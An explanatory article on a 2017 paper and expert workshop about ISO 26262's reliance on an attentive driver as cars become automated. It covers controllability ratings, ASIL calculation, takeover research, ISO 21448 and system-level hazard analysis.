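# Why Functional Safety Experts Worry About Vehicle Autonomy: The 2017 Paper by Monkhouse, Habli, McDermid and Co-authors

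## The paper, its workshop and the standard it examined

*Why functional safety experts worry about automotive systems having increasing autonomy* (2017) is a six-page conference paper on whether ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, still works when cars take over more of the driving. Helen Monkhouse, an automotive safety engineer, led the work and wrote the paper with Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid, Siddartha Khastgir and Gunwant Dhadyalla. They drew on a workshop in which 41 safety specialists and development engineers discussed the standard for about four hours. The group's view was that ISO 26262 depends on an attentive driver who can cope when something breaks, and that it suits simple, self-contained systems.

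The paper appeared in the proceedings of SmartWorld 2017, a group of computing conferences that ran together. The reference list of *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) places it in a workshop there called "Driver and Driverless Cars: Competition or Coexistence". Monkhouse worked at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA while doing a doctorate at the University of York, where McDermid and Habli supervised her. Her thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022), describes in detail how the workshop ran. It lists the paper under a slightly different title, ending in "Vehicle Systems Having Greater Autonomy".

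### Functional safety, from MISRA to ISO 26262

A modern car contains hundreds of electronic control units, several internal networks and megabytes of software. In *Automotive Functional Safety*, Kabir, Boddupalli and colleagues describe the goal of functional safety as assessing the danger that arises when these components malfunction. ISO 26262 defines functional safety more narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

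Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that nearly every word of that definition narrows the subject. Harm means injury to people, so a wrecked but empty car does not count. Nobody can remove all risk, so the aim is to reduce it to a level society accepts. A malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, so a system that does exactly what they intended and still steers into a barrier falls outside the definition.

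Automotive functional safety developed alongside engine electronics. In the early 1980s, embedded controllers began to replace mechanical ignition and fuel injection, and within a decade they handled functions ranging from the driver's accelerator demand to the air-fuel mix. Engineers worried about what a failed controller might do to the car. In the early 1990s, by Monkhouse's account, the UK government set up the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a consortium that published guidelines in 1994 for judging the safety implications of programmable vehicle systems.

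The MISRA guidelines included a method for rating risk based partly on controllability, which is how likely it is that the driver or others at risk can act in time to avoid harm. Monkhouse traces the automotive use of the idea to DRIVE, a set of European research projects from the same period. The DRIVE researchers sorted hazardous events into five classes, from "nuisance only", where no accident should follow, to "uncontrollable", where nothing a person does will help. A second project, CAST, then simulated some of these hazards and found that the results correlated with ratings engineers had already worked out at their desks.

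ISO 26262 followed in 2011, with a revised edition in 2018. Formally it adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics whose committee came mostly from the nuclear and offshore industries, but its emphasis is different. Engineers using IEC 61508 mostly add electronic safety functions to equipment that is already dangerous. In a car, the engineer starts by asking what happens if the electronics themselves go wrong. The MISRA practice of basing the answer partly on what the driver can manage carried over into ISO 26262 with small changes.

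### How a hazard gets its rating

The rating happens early, in a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers write down what the system is supposed to do and list the ways it could malfunction. They consider each malfunction in different driving situations and keep the combinations that could hurt someone. They then score each of these "hazardous events" for severity (S), which is how bad the injuries could be, exposure (E), which is how often the car is in that kind of situation, and controllability (C).

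*Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) sets out the severity and exposure classes used below. The percentages for the controllability classes come from an annex to Part 3 of the standard and refer to drivers or other people on the road.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
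| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

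Exposure, the score newcomers most easily misread, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It does not measure how often the fault occurs, because the analysis assumes the fault has occurred.

A lookup table turns the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Schildbach gives a shortcut, which is adding S, E and C. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A total of 6 or less, or a zero for any of the three scores, means QM ("quality management"), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough. The shortcut agrees with all 36 cells of the table that Khastgir and colleagues adapt from the standard. Half of those cells are QM, and only one (S3, E4, C3) is ASIL D.

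The ASIL depends heavily on the driver's ability to control a fault. Above the QM threshold, a change of one controllability class changes the ASIL by one level, as does a change of one severity class. Because a zero rating overrides the other ratings, a fault that could kill on any journey needs no ASIL if people can generally control it.

The letter then determines how much work the developers have to do. In software unit testing, deliberately injecting faults is "recommended" for ASIL A to C and "highly recommended" for ASIL D. Comparing the code back to back with the model behind it becomes highly recommended from ASIL C, and Khastgir and colleagues note that this step alone adds considerable cost. Hardware has numerical targets, which Schildbach gives as 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C.

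This example and its ratings are invented. A lane-centring system, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, stops steering halfway round a motorway bend. The car starts to run wide at speed, towards a barrier or another lane, and someone could die, so the severity is S3. Many people drive round motorway bends on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. The driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, feels the car drift and steers it back, as almost anyone would, so the controllability is C1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives the hazardous event a rating of ASIL B.

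The engineers would next write a safety goal, such as that the system must not stop steering without warning, and the goal would inherit the B rating. The S3 and E4 ratings come from physics and traffic, but the C1 rating depends on the person in the driver's seat and holds only while that person is paying attention.

It is hard to show that 99% of drivers could do this. Ellims and Monkhouse describe the problem in *Agonising over ASILs*, having met it while developing electric motors that sit inside the wheels. If the motor on one side delivers the wrong torque, the car veers off its path. They argued that severity and exposure are more or less fixed for any given situation, so controllability is the main thing a designer can influence. The annex gives examples of how drivers avoid harm, but little help with gathering evidence for a particular rating.

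Ellims and Monkhouse injected torque faults into a test car and estimated the driver's reaction time in 89 runs. In the single event they plotted in detail, the steering correction began about 0.2 seconds after the fault and was complete by about 0.5 seconds. That is fast enough to count as a reflex, and it matched other researchers' findings for cars pushed sideways by wind gusts or steering errors. Braking looked much worse, with published reaction times ranging from 0.32 seconds to more than 4, and some drivers in emergencies braking too little, too late or not at all. Ellims and Monkhouse concluded that drivers respond dependably when they have a learned reflex for the situation, and that after the first half second nobody can be sure what will happen.

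On that evidence, the C1 rating in the lane-centring case looks defensible, at least for a driver already holding the wheel, because steering a drifting car back into line is among the most practised driving skills. The rating would be harder to defend for a fault that required a hard emergency stop.

Most ratings, however, come from expert judgement rather than test runs, and experts differ. Khastgir and colleagues (Khastgir and Dhadyalla also worked on this paper) complain that the standard contains sample tables but no method for arriving at a score, so two teams, or the same team on two occasions, can rate the same event differently. Manufacturers also have a financial reason to prefer a lower rating. Ellims and Monkhouse warn of "salami slicing", in which an analyst divides a driving situation into ever rarer cases until the exposure score falls. Khastgir and colleagues gave a group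 of international experts explicit rules for scoring severity and controllability, then recalibrated the rules after seeing how the experts used them. This reduced the variation, though the researchers caution that any rule that needs interpretation brings it back.

### The driver the standard takes for granted

Safety engineers have long disagreed over scores, and better rules can reduce that disagreement. Monkhouse makes a more fundamental criticism in her thesis. She argues that when engineers rate the controllability of a hazard in the car's movement, they rely on three assumptions about the driver that ISO 26262 never states.

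The first is that the driver is always in the control loop and responsible for what the vehicle does. She traces this to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the international treaty that sets standard traffic rules, including drivers' obligations. The second is that the driver is aware of the surroundings. Someone who is steering and braking all the time has to keep track of the traffic, the road surface and how the car is responding, so the engineer can assume they have noticed the lorry ahead. The third is that the driver can cope if a failed system simply switches off.

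All of this is reasonable in a conventional car. One of Monkhouse's examples is electronic engine control, where software continuously compares the torque the driver requests through the accelerator pedal with an estimate of what the engine is delivering. The engineers set a limit that a driver can handle. For instance, the car must not exceed the requested acceleration by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. If the two torque figures diverge, the software restricts the engine or shuts it down. The driver is already watching the road and can slow the car by lifting off the pedal or braking, so the engineers don't have to design a backup for the driver.

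The standard does not state these assumptions, so it is fair to ask whether they are in it or only in Monkhouse's reading of it. Its definition of controllability covers "the driver or other persons potentially at risk", but its examples are mostly of things a driver does. Ellims and Monkhouse counted 14 suggested actions for avoiding harm in the annex, and 12 of them were either keeping to the intended path or braking to slow or stop the vehicle. Schildbach, who came to the standard from control engineering, also found the third assumption in it. He says engineers tacitly assume that the vehicle is safe once it has detected a fault and switched the function off, and objects that an automated vehicle has to keep operating.

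How far the assumptions fail depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual measure of this is the SAE levels, named after the engineering society that publishes them.

- At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with help from systems such as anti-lock brakes.
- At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, as adaptive cruise control does.
- At Level 2 it controls both, and the driver must still watch the road and step in at any moment.
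- At Level 3 the car also watches the road, within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 it needs no human rescue so long as it stays within those conditions, which might be a mapped district or a fixed shuttle route.
- At Level 5 the conditions fall away and the car can drive anywhere.

At some point on that list, there is no longer a driver like the one in the engine-control example. Monkhouse and her co-authors wanted to know what people who apply ISO 26262 professionally thought about that.

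### Forty-one people and four hours

Monkhouse was invited to run a workshop on automated driving safety at a functional safety conference, which the events company IQPC held in March 2017. The 41 participants came mainly from automotive suppliers and universities. The group was knowledgeable but included fewer people from car manufacturers, which have to combine the suppliers' systems and answer for the finished vehicle.

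The session followed the World Café format, in which people discuss a topic in small groups for a set time and then move on. Automotive IQ, announcing a different workshop that Khastgir ran at another IQPC conference, described four 25-minute rounds, with people changing tables in between, followed by a "harvest" at which everyone shared their results. Monkhouse split her participants into five groups to discuss four topics, which were the current scope of ISO 26262, the HARA process, controllability, and safety concepts (the plans for what a system should do when it detects a fault). For the controllability round, she gave them the MISRA diagram of a driver in control of a vehicle to consider.

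The researchers then used thematic analysis on the transcripts, marking recurring ideas in what people said and grouping them into themes. This is a sensible way to find out what worries a profession when nobody has yet listed the worries, because a tick-box questionnaire would have needed that list in advance. However, Monkhouse's account gives no count of how many participants supported each theme, only phrases such as "many participants". Readers therefore can't tell whether a theme was shared across the whole room or came mainly from one table.

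Before the discussion began, the organisers also briefed the participants on controllability, the assumptions implicit in ISO 26262 and how much control a driver gives up at each level of automation. They introduced two well-known papers on how people deal with automation, one by Lisanne Bainbridge and one by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Both papers include warnings about how automation affects the people who must supervise it. The organisers also had a position of their own, as Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid had already published a paper on controllability in autonomous vehicles in 2015.

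This makes some of the findings weaker evidence than others. The experts agreed that the standard relies on an attentive driver shortly after hearing the organisers explain its assumptions about drivers. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they know the standard well and could have objected, but they did not reach the finding independently. The standard's own examples and Schildbach's separate reading support it at least as strongly. The points that go beyond the briefing, as Monkhouse reports it, are stronger evidence. They include the suggestion that a hazard analysis might have to cover the road infrastructure, or the rules by which vehicles from different manufacturers travel together in a road-train.

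The thesis reproduces 11 themes, numbered up to 15 with 2, 10, 11 and 13 missing, in two overlapping groups. One group covers how to understand and demonstrate safety within the existing process, including what happens to controllability, and the other covers complexity. Monkhouse saw three matters as directly relevant to her own research: a broader scope for hazard analysis, the management of growing complexity, and a possible change to the concept of controllability.

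## Controllability when driving is shared or handed over

Three of the workshop's themes concern the controllability score when the person it depends on is no longer driving. Theme 6 is that engineers cannot keep using controllability unchanged, and that the level of automation affects it further. Theme 7 is that controllability should cover other road users and the system itself as well as the driver. Theme 8 is that passing control between car and driver, in either direction, adds complexity and uncertainty.

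Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid had already addressed the subject in their 2015 paper, *The Notion of Controllability in an Autonomous Vehicle Context*, and Monkhouse later devoted a chapter of her thesis to it.

Participants wanted controllability ratings to take account of the driver's mental and emotional state, the road layout, the local driving culture and which function had failed. They also mentioned the "situations leading up to the hazardous situation", which conventional ratings can mostly leave out. Even if the fault, the car and the bend are identical, a driver who has spent the last ten minutes reading is not ready to steer, unlike one who has been steering all that time.

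To illustrate the point about other road users, Monkhouse uses a car that slows unexpectedly while automation controls the brakes. In a conventional analysis, engineers would usually assess what the car's own driver can do. Here the drivers behind must react in time, and their chances depend on how close they are. ISO 26262 already mentions other people at risk in its definition of controllability, so for this part of theme 7 engineers would mostly be applying existing wording. Rating the system's own ability to cope is a bigger change, because the standard has no classes for it.

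Controllability problems begin well before full automation. Adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, often cannot brake hard enough for a full emergency stop, so the driver has to notice when the car ahead is braking harder than the system can match. This replaces a task that people do well with monitoring, which they do badly. Lane-keeping assistance poses a worse problem. It steers when the driver lets the car drift, and Monkhouse observes that a driver who needs that help has probably lost track of the surroundings. If the system then fails and switches itself off, the driver has to take over without being ready to do so.

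Monkhouse suggests in her thesis that it may be right to drop controllability from the risk model when the car does all the driving. Later she keeps it for Levels 1 to 4 and drops it only at Level 5. The later position seems better, because a Level 4 vehicle can still have a remote operator who takes over when, for example, a broken-down lorry blocks the road.

### Asking for the driver back

Many participants thought that once a human has given up control, the system should not ask them to take it back, particularly when safety depends on a correct and timely response. They also saw a parallel with mode confusion in aviation, where a crew loses track of what the automation is doing.

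That view amounts to an objection to SAE Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Monkhouse connects it to a proposal by two human factors researchers, whom her thesis calls "Seppelt and Trent". The second name is a misprint for Trent Victor, who led research on automated vehicle safety at Volvo Cars. Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, suggested replacing the levels with two kinds of driving:

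- In shared driving (Levels 1 and 2), the system helps but the human remains responsible for safety and has to keep watching.
- In delegated driving (Levels 4 and 5), the system does the whole driving task and safety does not depend on a human taking over.

Level 3 does not fit this scheme because it lets drivers stop watching the road but still requires them to take over when asked. Seppelt and Victor advised staying at Level 2 until Level 4 was achievable. They argued that designers who know they cannot fall back on the driver will build in redundancy and meet stricter functional safety requirements. According to Monkhouse, the comments she received at the workshop supported this view.

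Part of the evidence for the proposal came from a 2013 driving simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Seppelt and Victor describe. The car drove itself towards an accident blocking its lane, and drivers got either five or seven seconds' notice to take over. The drivers given five seconds had enough time to avoid a collision, but they checked their mirrors less and braked when they should have steered. Across both groups, accelerations were nearly three times as high as those of people who had been driving manually and got no warning.

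Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take the wheel. In another study that Seppelt and Victor cite, this took about 10 seconds after a predictable handover and about 35 seconds after an unpredictable one. All of this assumes that the car requests a handover. If a sensor fails without the car detecting it, the car won't make a request, and a driver who is allowed to look away has no reason to look up. Seppelt and Victor considered such silent failures incompatible with Level 3.

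### The case for Level 3

Monkhouse writes that the pair reject the legitimacy of Level 3, which slightly overstates their position. They offered the two-way split as one of two options. The other was to accept the existing levels and make the best of them, with clearer displays, better-timed alerts and driver monitoring. They acknowledged that Level 3 might be a necessary step towards higher automation, "but then again maybe not", and that imperfect automation might still be safer than imperfect drivers.

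Regulators have since allowed Level 3 systems. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes.

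To address the takeover problem, the regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available and to keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. This normally starts at least ten seconds after the request, but can start sooner if there is a severe failure.

This partly answers the workshop's objection, because a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film is no longer the last safeguard. Ten seconds is also more than Gold's drivers had, though it is only about as long as people take to steady their steering after a handover they expected. The fallback manoeuvre covers a driver who does nothing, but it does much less for one who panics, grabs the wheel and swerves.

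Most of the evidence against Level 3 also counts against Level 2, which is a further difficulty with the two-way split. Seppelt and Victor describe research showing that people's vigilance declines steeply in the first half hour of a monitoring task. They also report simulator studies in which automating the steering alone drew drivers' eyes off the road about as much as automating steering and speed together. A Level 2 driver may get no warning before having to act, and Seppelt and Victor themselves say that five to seven seconds' notice is not feasible at that level. Level 2 drivers more or less have to sit and watch a machine work, and Monkhouse quotes the ergonomist Neville Stanton, who pointed out in a 2021 lecture that nobody loads a washing machine and then pulls up a chair to watch it.

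Inattention does not always make driving more dangerous overall. In a field trial of adaptive cruise control with collision warnings, drivers looked away more and did more secondary tasks, but they braked harshly less often, had fewer incidents and less often followed within half a second of the car ahead. The system kept a longer gap, which made up for the inattention. The trial tested a Level 1 system in normal driving, so it provides little evidence about a Level 3 handover, but it shows that the driver and the car need to be assessed together.

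The workshop's principle is most convincing where safety depends on a quick response. It is less convincing as a ban on all handovers, since asking the driver to take over adds little risk if the car can stay safe without them for as long as necessary. Human factors experts interviewed by Kyriakidis and co-authors similarly said that a car up to Level 4 should ensure safety while it changes between automated and manual driving.

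### The lane-centring example with nobody watching

The hypothetical lane-centring fault from earlier was rated ASIL B because an attentive driver could easily steer the car back. But the driver might instead be looking at a phone.

Suppose this driver's car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) round a bend with a radius of 750 metres, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, and its wheels point straight ahead once the system stops steering. After *t* seconds it is roughly (30*t*)² ÷ (2 × 750), or 0.6*t*², metres off the curve, so the driver has about 1.2 seconds before it crosses the lane line. By 2.4 seconds it is a full lane out, and at five seconds, the shorter of Gold's two warning times, it would be 15 metres off course if nothing had stopped it.

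A driver who has to look up, understand the problem and find the wheel will often be too late, so the controllability class depends on how many drivers are distracted when the fault occurs. If distracted drivers cannot recover and all the others can, C3 applies if more than one driver in ten is distracted, because fewer than 90% can then avoid harm. The total becomes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D, and the target for random hardware failures becomes ten times stricter.

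A manufacturer could not justify keeping the C1 rating by pointing to a Level 2 driver's duty to watch the road, because the score estimates what drivers will manage to do rather than what they ought to do. The simulator studies suggest that the lane-centring system itself makes distraction more likely, so the engineers must take this into account.

A Level 4 shuttle with no steering wheel has no driver to control a hazard. The simple approach is to fix C at 3 for every hazard, so that severity and exposure alone determine the rating. This leaves 12 of the 36 combinations in the standard's table. Three of the 12 are QM, compared with half of the full table. Of the rest, three are ASIL A, three are ASIL B, two are ASIL C and one is ASIL D.

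This is cautious and easy to apply, but it leaves out the most important design decision. The safety goal in the original example was that the system must not stop steering without warning. The shuttle has nobody to warn, so switching off is itself the hazard, and something has to keep steering until the vehicle has stopped somewhere reasonable. The D rating doesn't determine whether the developers should fit a second steering motor, or whether the shuttle should drive to the hard shoulder or stop where it is.

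### Ratings that already have a driver in them

Setting C to 3 for the new automation also leaves the ratings for the rest of the car unchanged. Engineers may have rated its brakes, steering and lights years earlier for a vehicle with a human driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that those ratings may have relied on actions the driver would take, and that the automation becomes responsible for all of those actions when the driver is removed.

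Some of the paper's examples of how drivers compensate for faults are easy to overlook. Drivers press harder if the brakes lose power assistance, and pump the pedal if the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road. They also hold the car steady after a tyre bursts, and use whatever light there is to stop if the headlamps fail at speed. A company that adds a self-driving kit to an existing car may never have seen the original safety analysis, so it may have to guess which of these skills the kit needs.

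Monkhouse's thesis gives an example of such an assumption. After reports in 2009 of power steering failures in older Minis, the manufacturer said that cars "can be driven perfectly safely without power steering assistance". That may be true for a human driver, who can still turn the wheel by hand, but a lane-centring system that steers through the power steering motor would be unable to steer if the motor failed.

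NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, found the same dependence when it studied the functional safety of a generic lane-centring system. In the appendices, it says it found no recalls directly attributable to lane keeping or lane centring, but notes that failures in the underlying steering or brakes could affect both.

Koopman and his co-authors recommend recovering the original assumptions where possible. Where the records are unavailable, they want developers to analyse the vehicle's components afresh and check that the automation can respond safely when each goes wrong. They also want developers to treat defects already reported in comparable production cars as credible faults, including unusual ones such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. They concede that the new analysis will struggle with the worst malfunctions, because developers may not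 know whether the base vehicle handles them on its own.

### Transferability and predictability

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) offers a more ambitious answer. It keeps the idea of avoiding harm in time but looks beyond the driver for the ability to do so. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The paper's two measures correspond closely to the extensions in theme 7, although it does not cite the 2017 paper.

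Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault can cause harm, without creating new hazards. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own actions. Each has four classes, and as with controllability, 0 is best.

| Class | Transferability (T) | Predictability (P) |
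|---|---|---|
| 0 | Backup takes over with no interruption | All checks within their limits |
| 1 | Reliable fallback with reduced function, such as reaching the shoulder | Occasional lapses, all explained |
| 2 | Partial or uncertain fallback, perhaps only a stop in lane | Some checks fail in identifiable conditions |
| 3 | No defined or achievable fallback | One check fails systematically, or several fail together |

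The predictability checks cover whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that setting, makes its intention clear, gives signals that match its movements, and brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst result determines the controllability class. Timing matters as much as clarity. If a pedestrian will step out in three seconds and needs one second to respond, the vehicle must make its intention clear within two.

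Shinde and colleagues then combine the classes into a single controllability figure. They start from the T number, add 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, and cap the total at 3.

They also distinguish the fallback that engineers designed from the fallback the vehicle can achieve in a particular place. The gap is the achievable T class minus the designed one, so a positive number means the evidence falls short of the claim. With a gap of 1, the developers must qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the vehicle drives. A gap of 2 or more invalidates the claim for those conditions unless the developers change the design or the conditions.

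As an invented example, suppose the driverless shuttle has a second steering controller that can bring it to the hard shoulder if the first one fails. This is nominally T1. At a stretch of roadworks, barriers close off the shoulder, so the shuttle can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1. If following drivers can generally see what the shuttle is doing (P1), the combined figure is C2. If they often cannot tell that it is about to stop (P2), the figure rises to C3. The operator might reasonably decide to keep the shuttle away from those roadworks.

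This is much more informative than rating everything C3, and it brings the decision about where to stop into the analysis. One weakness is that people may anticipate a hazard but be unable to avoid it. For example, a lorry driver ten metres behind the shuttle may see exactly what it is doing and still hit it.

A vehicle rated T0 and P0 would have a combined figure of C0, and under the ordinary rules a C0 hazard needs no ASIL, however deadly. The vehicle would then be exempt, because of its backup system, from the rigour that makes backup systems trustworthy. To prevent this, Shinde and colleagues describe the combined figure as supplementary evidence that does not replace the standard's own controllability score. They also say that good marks should not relax an ASIL, and forbid developers to count the same fallback both in the rating and as a safety measure. Yet they use the figure in the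 ASIL table to inform the controllability class, and note that good marks go with lower ASILs. A standards committee would have to decide whether the figure may lower an ASIL.

Shinde and colleagues report no tests of the scheme, but they propose injecting faults to measure transferability and studying human observers to measure predictability. They call their rule for combining the two classes illustrative, and the thresholds still need calibrating for each type of vehicle and driving condition.

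They want transferability classes to be based on a cautious lower estimate of how often the fallback works, not on the raw success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback succeeds at least 99% of the time, the proportion required of human drivers for C1, a developer would need 299 independent trials with no failures for each kind of fault and each set of conditions in the claim.

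## Hazards that do not come from a broken part

The workshop's other eight themes concern how engineers find hazards and test for them. A HARA identifies hazards caused by malfunctions, so it can miss those that arise when a car works as designed. It usually covers one system in one vehicle, but automated cars also depend on roads, radio links and other vehicles. Testing is limited because an automated car will meet more situations than anyone can try in advance, and because some of its software is trained on examples.

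### Dangerous with nothing broken

Monkhouse reports that participants wanted hazard analysis to cover the effects of the intended function as well as its malfunctions. One of them asked, "what does it mean for an autonomous system to fail?" A participant also warned that a specification "cannot contain a complete description of the world", so checking a car against its specification would leave gaps. A month before the workshop, Ward, Birch and Cousen's *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy* (2017) listed similar issues beyond the scope of ISO 26262, including the safety of the intended function and the need to keep operating after a failure.

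A faulty brake controller could cause the unexpected braking in Monkhouse's example, and a HARA should find that cause. But ISO (2022), the international standards body, describes another cause in ISO 21448. An emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although every component is working. Engineers often guard against failures by adding a second component, but a second camera of the same type could misread the same sign.

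In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes the crash without reporting a broken part. The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was unavoidable. Uber's designers had suppressed braking in that situation to avoid reacting to false alarms. They relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the most probable cause, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and the state's oversight of testing.

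### How ISO 21448 deals with it

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards from a system that has no broken part but is inadequate for the situation. ISO explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe. ISO acknowledges that an inadequate design could be called a kind of fault, but it needs different remedies from a broken part.

The analysis starts with a "functional insufficiency". This may be a gap in the specification, such as an incomplete rule for following distance, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. It does no harm until a "triggering condition" exposes it, as the road sign did in the braking example. The car then behaves dangerously, and anyone in the way gets hurt unless someone regains control in time.

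The driver's behaviour is part of this analysis. In ISO's example of a Level 2 highway system, an accident requires three things at once: a condition that makes the car follow the wrong path, an inattentive driver, and another condition that stops the monitoring camera from detecting the inattention. Developers have to consider an inattentive driver because they can foresee one. This partly corrects the assumption that drivers are attentive, which worried the workshop's participants.

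Developers must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They might derive a limit from traffic statistics, or compare an unwanted nudge from lane-keeping assistance with a gust of wind that drivers already cope with. They then set a test target, such as a set number of hours without dangerous behaviour.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazards, developers can improve the system or restrict where it operates. For unknown ones, they have to look for them using simulation, track tests and long periods of road driving. The 2022 edition added a clause on what to do once customers are using the function. This approach is a reasonable answer to the participant who said no specification could describe the whole world, but nobody can directly count the hazards still undiscovered.

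### A safety argument in four states

Developers who follow ISO 21448 still have to explain why their particular car is safe. They do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, by Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), proposes a way to organise a safety case. Its nine authors, including Monkhouse and Habli, wrote it for the MISRA consortium.

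The argument depends on whether the automated feature is driving and whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the feature was designed for. Birch and colleagues illustrate the argument with a feature that drives in highway traffic jams.

| State | Feature | Car | Traffic jam example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Inside the ODD | The car follows a queue in clear weather |
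| 2 | On | Outside the ODD | Visibility drops while the feature is driving |
| 3 | Off | Inside the ODD | The driver is in the queue but has not switched the feature on |
| 4 | Off | Outside the ODD | The driver is still on the way to the highway |

Birch and colleagues count eight possible moves between these states. They leave out direct moves between 1 and 4 and between 2 and 3, because these would require the feature to switch on or off at the exact moment the car crossed the boundary.

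State 2 needs the most care. If fog forms while the feature is driving, the car moves from State 1 to State 2, and reaches State 4 when the driver takes over. Developers must show that the feature detects the change in time, then either returns control to an alert driver or brings the car to a safe condition. They must also show that the feature never takes the car out of its ODD by itself, and that common, predictable conditions don't regularly force it to hand back control. The last requirement stops a manufacturer from choosing a convenient ODD and leaving the driver to deal with ordinary weather.

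The top-level claim is that the intended function, including its foreseeable misuse, creates no unreasonable risk. For the period before release, this claim divides into one claim for each state. The claims for States 1 and 2 cover both driving while in the state and leaving it. The claims for States 3 and 4 cover only leaving the state, since the feature is not driving in either.

Birch and colleagues call this an initial structure, and they left faults, cybersecurity and most of what happens after release for later work. The structure also relies on the car detecting when it has left its ODD, but a sensor that works poorly in fog may also be poor at detecting the fog.

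### Beyond the single vehicle

Participants expected the number of hazardous events to grow, because engineers would have to consider more of the people who could be harmed. For example, unexpected braking can endanger people in the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared for two seconds, cutting its speed by 12 metres per second. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard to the same speed, the gap shrinks by 12 × 1.5 = 18 metres.

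If the second car was one second behind, its gap shrinks from 30 metres to 12. If it was half a second behind, it had a gap of only 15 metres and hits the car in front at about 6 metres per second, or 22 km/h. People in a modern car would probably survive that collision, but a motorcyclist might not, so the analysts need to rate these cases separately. There are more cases if only some of the following vehicles receive a radio warning.

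Workshop participants therefore called for a HARA at several levels, covering the vehicle, the driver and the environment (theme 14). They also wanted failure-handling plans to include roadside equipment and other vehicles (theme 9). Monkhouse describes how the levels might fit together. A supplier analyses a system using assumptions about the vehicle, the manufacturer analyses the vehicle using assumptions about the road, and the road equipment supplier makes assumptions about the vehicles. Someone then has to check that these assumptions agree. She writes that the aerospace industry has precedents for this, but that carmakers do not typically do it.

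Monkhouse's road-train example shows how a collision can happen without a broken part. Trucks of different makes might be travelling at 25 metres per second, 10 metres apart. If the leading truck brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 45 metres. The truck behind can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 63 metres. Even if it reacts instantly, it needs about 18 metres more than the truck in front and has only 10, so it hits that truck.

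Both trucks' brakes work as their makers intended. The mistake is in the road-train's rules, which should have required a longer gap, limited how hard the leader may brake, or put the truck with the weakest brakes in front. A manufacturer that analysed only its own truck could easily miss this. The participants suggested analysing the rules themselves, which Monkhouse notes engineers had already done for the M42 smart motorway in England.

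Burton and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real regulations. On a smart motorway, drivers must leave a lane marked with a red X. In 2021, the rules for automated lane keeping did not mention these signs or require the car to be able to change lanes. The later amendment permits lane changes, but that does not ensure that a car will obey the sign.

ISO 21448 helps a little, because it requires developers to consider maps and messages from the road if these could affect safety. MISRA (2024), a white paper to which Monkhouse contributed, covers the wider problem. It splits the claim that road transport is safe into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. Even if all three claims are true, road transport may still be unsafe, because one organisation may have made a false assumption about another's work or the parts may interact unexpectedly.

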